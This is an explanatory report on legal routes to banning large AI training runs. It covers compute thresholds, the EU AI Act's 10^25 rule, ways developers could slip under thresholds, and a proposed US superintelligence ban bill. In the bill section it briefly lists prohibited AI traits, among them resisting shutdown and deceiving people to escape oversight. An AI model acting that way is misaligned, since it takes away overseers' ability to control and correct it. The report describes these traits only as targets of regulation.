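# How a National Government Could Legally Ban Large AI Training Runs

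## What a training ban would prohibit and who could enact it

A training ban legally forbids training artificial intelligence models with more than a set amount of computation. It can be permanent or a pause that ends on a set date or once some condition is met. Proponents mostly worry that criminals could misuse systems more capable than today's, or that such systems might pursue goals their makers never intended. As of early December 2026, no country appears to have enacted a ban. Several governments have laws that use the same measure, the amount of training computation, for milder purposes, and at least one proposed US statute would pause training above 10^25 operations.

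### Training runs and training compute

The model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. The computer passes data through the model, measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this an enormous number of times. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes two stages of training for language models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In pretraining, the model learns the regularities of text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, it learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Once training ends, the developer can run many copies of the model, and a training ban alone does not stop anyone from doing that.

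Training compute is the total number of operations, or single arithmetic steps, that chips perform in a training run. Most are floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point), often written as "FLOP" in the literature. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9×10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations would take a single chip about a thousand years. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute at which a legal rule begins to apply.

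Lawmakers would presumably rather regulate dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then a ban on making it has failed. A ban can instead limit training compute, which a developer can estimate from the plan for the run. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out chips, can verify the figure without seeing trade secrets. Compute is linked to ability through what researchers call scaling laws, under which a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Lower error tends to go with greater ability. Cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

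*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that a large training run is detectable because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. A government can also deny someone access to chips much more easily than to data or algorithms, which anyone can copy.

Compute is still only a proxy for danger, since some large models may be fairly harmless and some small specialised ones may be dangerous. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use a threshold as a first filter to select models for notification and testing, and not as the sole basis for deciding which restrictions a developer ultimately faces. They accept precautionary measures tied to compute, provided the regulator can lift them if they turn out to be unnecessary. A permanent ban at a fixed threshold would conflict with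 this advice more than a pause with a workable exit condition would.

The drafter of a ban also has to decide which computation counts. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that scaling laws describe pretraining and that later stages usually added around 1% to the total (about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of). Many different companies may also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which would make measuring each round impractical. But they also cite estimates that work after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Leaving out this later work probably matters little for a reporting duty, but it creates a loophole in a ban, because a developer could stop pretraining just below the threshold and put the rest of its compute into reinforcement learning.

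### From operations to chips, days and dollars

A number like 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) means little until someone turns it into hardware. The sum is short:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

Analysts commonly use Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip as a yardstick. Its theoretical peak is about 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format common in training, but real runs reach perhaps 40% of that. Meta got between 380 and 430 trillion per chip when it trained the largest Llama 3 model on some 16,000 H100s. At 4×10^14 useful operations per second, a fair working figure, one chip performs 1.44×10^18 operations per hour. A training run of 10^25 operations would therefore take about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. At $3.38 per chip-hour, the median on-demand rental price in August 2026, it would cost about $23 million.

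| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 100,000 chips | Cost at $3.38 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | 29 days | 3 days | $23 million |
| 4.3×10^25 | 30 million | 123 days | 12 days | $100 million |
| 10^26 | 69 million | 289 days | 29 days | $235 million |
| 5×10^26 | 347 million | about 4 years | 145 days | $1.2 billion |

The $100 million row is there because one US bill defines the models it covers by that cost instead of by a number of operations. Unlike a threshold set in operations, the amount of computing a cost threshold allows depends on prices. Rental prices for the same chip in 2026 ranged from $1.49 an hour on some marketplaces to $12.29 at one of the big cloud companies, so $100 million could buy anywhere from about 1.2×10^25 to 9.7×10^25 operations. Whoever determines the market price therefore has a good deal of power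 over who such a law covers.

The table's dollar figures are accurate only to within a factor of two or three. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, provides a check. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 operations, making it the largest publicly known run. It separately estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. For a run of that size, the table gives 347 million hours and more than twice the cost. Part of the difference arises because Epoch AI's figures imply more useful work from each chip. The larger part arises because Epoch AI assumes a lower rental price of about $2 an hour, at which 10^25 operations would cost only $14 million.

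The H100's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. If a law counts every operation alike, a developer who trains in 8-bit could reach the threshold in roughly half the time and for half the money.

Epoch AI considers training runs longer than about nine months uneconomic, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer who starts later can overtake one who started earlier. A run of 10^26 operations takes slightly more than nine months on 10,000 H100s, so a developer who wants to exceed that amount needs newer chips or a larger cluster, and large clusters are hard to hide.

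### Which models lie above the line

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, including OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at an estimated 2.1×10^25. A ban at 10^25 in force since 2023 would have prohibited the training of most of the best-known models of the period. Far fewer models exceed 10^26 operations. The first in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80.

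New evidence suggests that the higher threshold of 10^26 operations covers fewer models than people assumed. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, says that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer operations than that. He said that some had taken far fewer, and that the models below the threshold included ones that had advanced the state of the art. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" models. That seems right, although Nesov's own numbers for those two models are guesses.

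McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress, which is a problem for any fixed threshold. If each operation yields more capability every year, a ban on training runs above 10^26 operations would permit steadily stronger models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 as the threshold for regulating large developers. A ban at that level would cover more of the models that matter, but it would also cover runs costing as little as $14 million to $23 million, which many companies could afford.

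Cost barely restrains the leading developers at either level. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 operations would cost 2% to 3% of that at the median rental price.

Most training compute figures for individual models are outside estimates, since the leading companies generally keep the real figures secret. When Epoch AI infers compute from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is too imprecise for a court to convict anyone. A workable ban therefore needs a duty to disclose training compute, inspectors, or both.

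### How a ban differs from reporting, licensing and stop orders

A training ban with a threshold of 10^26 operations would make a planned run of 2×10^26 operations illegal once it passed the threshold, or from the start if the law also forbade attempts. Officials would not have to show that the model would be dangerous, and the developer's precautions would be no defence.

Licensing also makes the run illegal by default, but an official can approve it. If the licensing office never approves any runs, licensing has the same effect as a ban. The dispute under licensing is over the criteria for approval and how long the official may take to decide.

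Under a reporting duty, a developer may go ahead with a training run but must tell the government about it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, imposed such a duty. Companies had to notify the government of ongoing or planned work on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, describe how they protected the model weights, and share the results of safety tests.

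A stop order takes effect later than a ban and applies more narrowly. A developer may train until an official orders it to halt, usually based on findings about a particular model. The developer can contest those findings. Bills that would create such powers went before the US Congress in July 2026.

Limits on release do not restrict training. The developer may finish the model and perhaps use it in-house, but may not sell it or publish the weights. Supporters of a training ban think these limits come too late, because a finished model can leak and its developer can use it privately.

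Companies can also limit their own training. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, under which laboratories would adopt common limits, based partly on prediction error in pretraining. Each laboratory would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a given milestone. This resembles a pause with an exit condition, but it is voluntary, so a company could abandon it without a legislature's approval.

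### The law as it stands

Nearly all the laws now in force are of the milder kinds. Chee (2026), in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*, surveyed the European Union, the United States, China and Singapore in September 2026. The EU's AI Act bans some systems for what they do, such as manipulating people, but not for how much computation went into them. Under the Act, a threshold of 10^25 operations triggers duties for the developer. China has rules on the legality of data, the labelling of content and the protection of minors. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and rules for particular sectors, and the United States has no national AI law.

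American states have passed laws instead, but a developer who complies with them may train a model of any size. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Developers of such models must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and tell the authorities about incidents, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws in the same terms. Illinois, whose governor signed its law in July 2026, also requires a yearly audit by an outside firm. The laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in practice includes every major company.

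According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports stronger national rules and has proposed five elements that federal legislation should contain at a minimum.

### Four routes to a ban

A government could impose a training ban by statute, executive order, court ruling or treaty. A legislature passes a statute (in the United States, Congress does, normally with the president's signature), and it binds every person and company it covers unless a court strikes it down. The president, acting alone, can issue an executive order that directs federal agencies, but it binds private developers only where a statute or the Constitution supplies the power. A judge can issue a ruling only in a case that somebody has brought, and if the ruling is an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, the court can punish a defendant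 for contempt if they disobey it. National governments make treaties, which bind them towards one another. A treaty generally reaches a country's companies only once that country has passed implementing legislation, a domestic statute that makes the treaty's terms enforceable.

These routes are less separate than the list suggests. A president who wants to halt private training by order has to find a statute that allows it, and a judge needs an existing law that the developer has broken or is about to break. Most treaties would also need a vote in the legislature. The faster routes are also less durable. Biden's reporting rule took effect through a presidential signature and was removed the same way, whereas undoing a statute requires passing another one.

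## How the EU AI Act draws a line by computing power

The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member governments adopted in 2024, contains the most developed compute threshold now in force, set at 10^25 operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the duties above that threshold through its AI Office and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. A legislator who wanted to ban large training runs in Europe would start from this text, because its drafters have already had to settle some of the questions a ban raises, such as what counts as training and who is responsible for a model that several companies have worked on.

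### A presumption at 10^25 operations

The threshold applies only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines loosely as models with "significant generality" that can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb that is easier for developers to check. A model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only plays chess, forecasts the weather or transcribes speech does not count, even if it was trained with 10^24 operations, because its task is too narrow. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

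*Article 51*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also put a model below this threshold in the same category, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

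Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well ahead, so they usually know before the run ends. A training ban would need a similarly early trigger, because a notice that arrived once the model was finished would be too late to prevent it.

The developer can contest the presumption in its notification by arguing that its model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. This works tolerably well when there is a model to examine. Under a ban, the developer would have to make the argument about a model that does not exist yet, and an official who accepted it would in effect be issuing a licence.

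The Commission can change the computing threshold without a new statute by adopting a delegated act, a rule made under a power that the legislature has given it. The new threshold takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council (the ministers of the member governments) objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by three months or revoke the Commission's power.

So far, the pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher to spare local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission's priorities for the year included reviewing the threshold. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) found that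 by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the threshold.

The Commission almost certainly could not use this power to turn the threshold into a ban. Under the EU treaties, a delegated act may change only the non-essential elements of a law, and it is hard to see how whether an activity is legal could be non-essential.

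### How the Commission counts

The Act counts "cumulative" computation. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, this includes pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work meant to improve the model before deployment. This count is broader than the pretraining-only one that Heim and Koessler prefer, and it is safer for a ban because developers can't get under the limit by shifting computation from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

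The guidelines allow for two ways of estimating the total. One starts from the hardware, as in the sum of chips, speed and seconds given earlier. The other starts from the model's design:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or fragment of a word, and training a language model usually takes six operations per weight per token. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2×10^25 operations, just over the line. Each of the two estimates can be used to check the other, but both rely on the developer's own data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU has no independent technical means of verifying the figures that developers report.

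The legal treatment of later changes to a model depends on who makes them. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, a model that its original developer keeps training, before or after release, remains the same model in law no matter how much compute is used. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for it as a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Where the original figure is unknown, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives a fallback threshold of one third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk.

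Suppose company A trains a model with 9×10^24 operations and publishes the weights, and company B trains it further with 2.9×10^24. The resulting model has taken 1.19×10^25 operations in total. On the one-third test alone, B has no duties, because it added less than a third of A's total, which is 3×10^24. An April 2025 draft had a better rule for such cases. As Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* describes it, B could take on the systemic-risk duties if it knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, that the combined total exceeded 10^25. A training ban would need a rule at least as strict as the draft's.

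### Withdrawal, recall and fines

The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 and test a model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024), it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with €50 billion in annual turnover, it is €1.5 billion, several times the rental cost of a run of 10^26 operations.

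The AI Office sent its first formal information requests later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set dealt with safety and security. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It does not appear to have withdrawn a model yet. Withdrawing an American company's model would be politically risky. When the EU fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump warned of "a very big price", according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous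 AI Tests Regulators*.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gave the AI Office more power over AI systems (products such as chatbots) when the same company makes both the system and its underlying model. The Office's officials may now enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms. They can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that resists. The right of entry covers only premises inside the EU, so it does not extend to a data centre in Texas.

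### Do these powers reach training?

The EU AI Act mostly does not apply to AI models before their release. Article 2(8), quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" until the model goes on the market or into service. Models built and used solely for scientific research remain exempt even after that. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models still in research, development or prototyping. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exemption in the same way. Its stated purpose is to respect the freedom of science, according to the relevant recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

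A company could therefore train a model with 10^27 operations in Frankfurt, never release it, and arguably have no obligations to the Commission. However, some lawyers argue that using a model inside the developer's own business counts as putting it into service, so the Act applies unless the sole purpose is scientific research. They concede that the work before internal use is probably exempt.

The exemption covers less academic research than it appears to. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the drafters did not account for researchers' habit of publishing models alongside papers on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which can bring the work back within the law. The exemption therefore protects a company that keeps its model secret more than a university that publishes one.

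Some provisions do apply during training. The guidelines treat a model's life as starting with the large pretraining run, and the duty to notify the Commission can arise before that run ends. Further training of a model already on the market legally counts as part of the same model, so the duty to reduce risks still applies. The Commission might therefore argue that Article 93 lets it request a pause in the next round of training as a risk-reduction measure. This is the closest the Act comes to a stop order, but the argument would fail for a new model trained from scratch. For such a model, the Commission's leverage is the threat of keeping the finished product out of a large market, and a developer can decide to sell elsewhere.

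### Adding a training ban to the Act

Article 5 lists prohibited practices, such as manipulating people, and the EU recently added to the list. The July 2026 amendments prohibited systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) records that the Commission published the wider package on 19 November 2025. The Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, the Council voted on 29 June, and the new prohibitions took effect on 2 December. The process took just over a year, which is quick for the EU, but few people defend these products, and a training ban would face opponents with more money.

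The new prohibitions cover the sale and use of such systems, and their recitals expressly leave providers free to develop the underlying technical capabilities. A training ban would break with that pattern and require more than an extra line in Article 5. It would have to cover models as well as systems, name training itself as the forbidden act, override the research exclusions that would otherwise cancel it, and apply to anyone who trains in the EU, whether or not they sell there. The Commission is the obvious enforcer because it already has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. If the ban shared the existing penalty for prohibited practices, the maximum fine would rise to 7% of turnover or €35 million. Legislators could also put pressure on developers abroad by forbidding the sale in Europe of any model trained above the compute threshold, wherever the training took place.

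Developers would probably challenge the ban's legal basis. The July amendments rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that improve the internal market. Developers could argue that abolishing an activity does not improve the market in it, and the Court of Justice annulled a tobacco advertising ban on this ground in 2000. The court later upheld an EU ban on selling a form of oral tobacco, however, because national rules had diverged and traders faced obstacles. A training ban tied to the sale of models fits the later case better than a ban on computing alone. The fallback, Article 352, requires all 27 governments to agree.

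The other likely challenge rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects scientific research and the freedom to conduct a business. Legislators may limit these freedoms if the limit is proportionate. The European Union defended its image prohibitions partly on the ground that they were narrow. A ban on every training run above a set size would be less targeted and would also stop some harmless models. Its defenders would need to show why testing and conditions on release are not enough, and a time limit or a workable condition for lifting the ban would help their case. EU courts do let legislators act as a precaution before the science is settled.

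### Whether one member state could go first

A member state that banned large training runs on its own would conflict with the Act's purpose of setting common rules across the EU. The opening recital says the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act itself authorises them to. Once the EU has harmonised a field under Article 114, a state that wants a stricter new rule needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, a problem specific to that state, and the Commission's approval. A ban based on fear of runaway AI would not fit these conditions well.

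Even so, a member state has a respectable argument for a ban on training. The recital refers to systems rather than models, and recitals do not create law. More importantly, the Act excludes development before release, so the EU has arguably not harmonised training at all and has left it to national parliaments. A ban would still have to respect the treaties' freedoms to set up a business and provide services across borders, which again means a proportionality test. A ban on training within the country would stand a better chance than a ban on selling models that are lawfully on the market elsewhere in the EU, because a sales ban would directly conflict with the Act.

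National security offers a separate justification for a national ban. The EU treaties make it the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act preserves that. But the Court of Justice has held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. It would need evidence of a real threat and a measure proportionate to it, such as a ban limited to training runs whose weights a hostile state might steal. The security exception also weakens any EU-wide ban, because the Act does not cover AI systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a ministry's own training run would probably be exempt too.

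A developer could challenge the national ban in that country's courts, which must set aside domestic law that conflicts with EU law. The developer could also rent chips in another country.

### Ways around the number, and wording to close them

However a ban is enacted, its drafters must deal with the fact that a threshold measures only one input, and a developer can try to build the same model with less computing power. Under the present Act, staying below 10^25 spares a developer some testing and paperwork. A ban would create a far greater incentive to stay below the threshold, because the developer's business could depend on it.

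*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute several techniques save. The following results come from applying those estimates to a ban at 10^25 operations.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | New run that might match one of 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing an earlier model as a teacher or starting point | up to 10 times | 10^24 |
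| Enlarging a smaller trained model | 20% to 76% | 2.4×10^24 to 8×10^24 |
| 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer | about 100 times | 10^23 |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more per answer, for maths and coding | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10^21 to 10^22 |

These numbers are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the numbers come from experiments others designed for other purposes, and that the savings hold only within limits. Even if the true savings are several times smaller, the loopholes are large.

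A developer could try to stay under a limit of 10^25 operations by splitting one run over several companies or countries, or by stopping at 9.9×10^24 operations, saving the weights and starting a "new" run from them. It could also train several smaller models and merge them. The remedy is to count every operation that contributed to the final weights or to any earlier version of them, whoever performed it and wherever. This rule burdens downstream developers, because the total includes computation done before they received the model. If an open model has already used 9.9×10^24 operations, a small firm that spends about $200,000 on fine-tuning it would exceed the limit and break the law. A knowledge requirement like the one in the EU's April 2025 draft protects a firm that doesn't know the model's history, but it also protects one that deliberately avoids finding out.

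**Fine-tuning an existing model.** Dozens of models have already been trained with more than 10^25 operations. If a ban at that threshold counted past computation, any further training of these models would be illegal, even to fix a safety fault. A ban therefore needs a clause for existing models that ignores past computation and limits how much anyone may add. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning produced a statistically significant gain, of about 2%, once it used 14.4% of the original compute, and they suggest counting it above 15%. That figure suits a reporting rule, but in a ban it would let every developer exceed the threshold by 15%. Reinforcement learning can probably also achieve more with that much compute than the older methods behind the estimate. A stricter law would count all training by the original developer and give the allowance only to others. It would also count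 the original and added computation together when anyone enlarges a trained model by adding weights and training it further.

**Distillation** trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so the student reaches similar ability with much less computation. The EU's count includes the operations a developer uses to generate synthetic data. Pistillo and Villalobos consider it unclear whether the teacher's own training counts when the teacher was below the threshold. Legislators could add the teacher's total to the student's, but so much text on the internet now comes from AI models that nearly every new model has had many teachers by accident. The rule would have to cover only deliberate and substantial use, and lawyers would dispute what both words mean. Pistillo and Villalobos instead propose assuming that reusing a model cuts the computation needed by a factor of up to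 10. In a ban, that would lower the threshold for such models to 10^24 operations, or roughly $1.4 million to $2.3 million of rented computing, which would bring in university laboratories and start-ups. Because 10 is the top of the range, this method would often overcount the computation behind a model.

A developer can get around a limit on training by moving computation to after training, because a model that works longer on each question can match one that took far more training. The developer pays for the extra computation with every answer, so this is a poor way to serve millions of customers but a good way to work on a few valuable problems. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take this later computation into account. A reporting rule can do so, but a ban would have to limit how long anyone may run a model on a task and monitor ordinary use to enforce that limit, which is much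 more intrusive than limiting training. A narrower clause would count later computation only when its results go back into the weights, as when a model generates thousands of attempted solutions and the developer trains on the best ones. Other later computation would still go uncounted, and I see no wording that would cover it without such intrusive monitoring.

Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold, even if every developer obeys the law. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years a run of 10^25 operations produces what once took 8×10^25. Legislators could write a declining threshold into the law, but if algorithms improve faster or slower than expected, the threshold will be too loose or too strict. They could let an agency adjust it, as the EU does, but lobbying there has been for a higher threshold, and a ban would need a lower one. Or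 they could extend the ban to any model that matches the performance of one trained above the threshold. A 2024 draft of a California bill had such a clause, which used benchmark results to compare models with those trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This approach also covers distillation. But developers would have to predict a model's performance before training it, and a court may refuse to punish someone for a wrong prediction.

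### Compute as a proxy for danger

These gaps have renewed a dispute over whether the size of a run is worth regulating at all. Heim and Koessler think rules based on training compute are relatively hard to evade, because for a given design and algorithm, less compute means a less capable model. They consider efficiency gains gradual enough for regulators to follow. Risk estimates and capability tests track danger better but are harder to carry out. The European Commission similarly calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but considers it the most suitable one for now.

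Critics answer that the relationship between computing power and capability is changing quickly, and that a threshold distorts developers' behaviour. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, has argued that thresholds ignore many techniques that greatly improve performance. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar, has objected that developers will tune their models to fall below the threshold without making them any less dangerous. The EU can partly address this because the Commission may designate a smaller model for the same rules if it turns out to be powerful. A ban on training could not correct the mistake this way, because the model would already exist by the time anyone discovered it.

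The critics are right that a compute limit will not separate dangerous models from safe ones for long. It can still slow the largest runs, which are the most likely to produce something new, and it gives officials a figure they can check before training starts. Heim and Koessler mention two reasons to raise a threshold over time: evidence that the models above it pose little risk, and falling costs that make it apply to ever smaller firms. Supporters of a ban would have trouble accepting the second reason, because cheaper access to the same abilities is part of what worries them.

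## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a proposed US statute

Congress could write a training ban directly into a statute. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, proposed one by introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House). The bill would forbid training that uses more than 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold but only adds duties above it.

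The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, based on what a system can do, regardless of how much computation went into it. It would also pause advanced AI, based on training compute, until a new federal department has its staff and rules in place.

### The permanent ban

The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A system that meets only the second condition would be illegal even if people still outperformed it at most tasks. The ban also covers systems that could easily be modified to gain these abilities, according to Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA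 podría tener un nuevo freno*, a Spanish account of the bill.

The sponsors narrowed this definition before they introduced the bill. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders had announced the forthcoming bill on September 3 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. Under that wording, a prosecutor could have argued that ordinary chatbots were already superintelligent, since they match skilled people in many subjects. The later wording is harder to satisfy, though a court would still have to decide which domains count and whether to compare the system with an average person or an expert.

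A further clause would matter sooner, because it concerns abilities short of superintelligence. Del Schlangen, who quotes the introduced text in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them, and using a system inside the company counts as deploying it. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. As Teknófilo describes the rest, they are:

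- getting into protected infrastructure without permission
- resisting being shut down
- making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons easier to obtain
- improving itself autonomously
- deceiving people to escape oversight

This clause depends only on what a model can do, so it would apparently cover small models as well as large ones. Unlike under a compute threshold, a developer planning a training run could not be sure that the resulting model would be legal. The criminal penalties apply to people who break the law recklessly, which in American law generally means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway without good reason. A company whose last model already did much of its research would find it hard to argue that it didn't know the next one might do more.

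### The pause at 10^25 operations

For the pause, the Act generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Counting integer operations stops developers from escaping the law by switching away from floating-point arithmetic. The threshold also covers models that a limit of 10^26 would miss, such as the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.

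The Act would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system during the pause, and would bar developers from deploying one they had not already released. According to Teknófilo, a developer could still alter a system to remove a precursor trait or to disable the system. The secretary of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year. Lowering it could help the law keep up with better algorithms, but if the secretary were free to move it in either direction, one who disliked the ban could raise it until hardly any run was covered.

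The pause has no fixed end date and lasts until the department is fully staffed and has made the required safety rules, which could take years. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, took a year to open and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, even though it had inherited staff and powers from older agencies. At the same pace, a pause enacted in mid-2027 would last until about the end of 2029.

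"Fully staffed" is an odd condition, since few agencies ever fill every post. Supporters of a long pause could argue that any vacancy keeps it in force, and developers would answer that Congress meant a department able to do its work. The president would have considerable control over how long the pause lasts, by nominating a secretary quickly or slowly, and so would the members of Congress who decide the department's budget. A president could also try to end the pause by pushing through thin rules in a few months, or prolong it by leaving the rules unfinished, at least until a developer persuaded a court that the delay was unreasonable.

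### Models already trained or in use

The pause forbids deploying unreleased systems, so people could keep using models that were already public when the law took effect. Companies regularly adjust the models they sell to correct faults or block new kinds of fraud. Under the pause, they could do so only if the change removed a precursor trait. A company that found its model giving dangerous medical advice could filter the answers or withdraw the product, but it could not retrain the model.

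The Act is stricter on finished models that a company uses only in-house. If "deploy" means the same in the pause as in the precursor clause, the company would have to stop using them. The EU's law may not cover such models.

None of this protects a model that has a precursor trait, because merely possessing such a model would be illegal. The department could order the owner to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Teknófilo reports that the system must be out of action within 30 days unless the trait is verified to have been removed. A company could carry out this order for a model on its own servers, but the order would be nearly unenforceable for a model whose weights are free to download, since thousands of people may hold copies and the government doesn't know who they are.

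Removing a trait may also be harder than the bill assumes. A model that can speed up AI research does so largely because it writes good code and can plan and interpret experiments. Removing those skills would make it unsuitable for most of the work customers pay for.

### Charters, approvals and inspection

After the pause, large training runs would become legal again, but only with permission. A company would need a federal charter to develop or distribute advanced models, much as a national bank needs one from the Treasury to open. Each model would also need approval before release. The department's rules would require companies to report their plans, have their models evaluated from training onwards and submit to audits. Its officials would have access to a company's systems, processes, staff and infrastructure, and a board of independent scientists would advise them.

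The bill would replace the pause on advanced AI with licensing but keep the prohibitions on superintelligence and precursor traits. It is unclear whether a charter would help a company whose model turned out to have one of the six precursor traits. The department would have to measure those traits reliably, and it would compete with the companies it inspects to hire people who can do so.

### Prison, industry bans and the corporate death penalty

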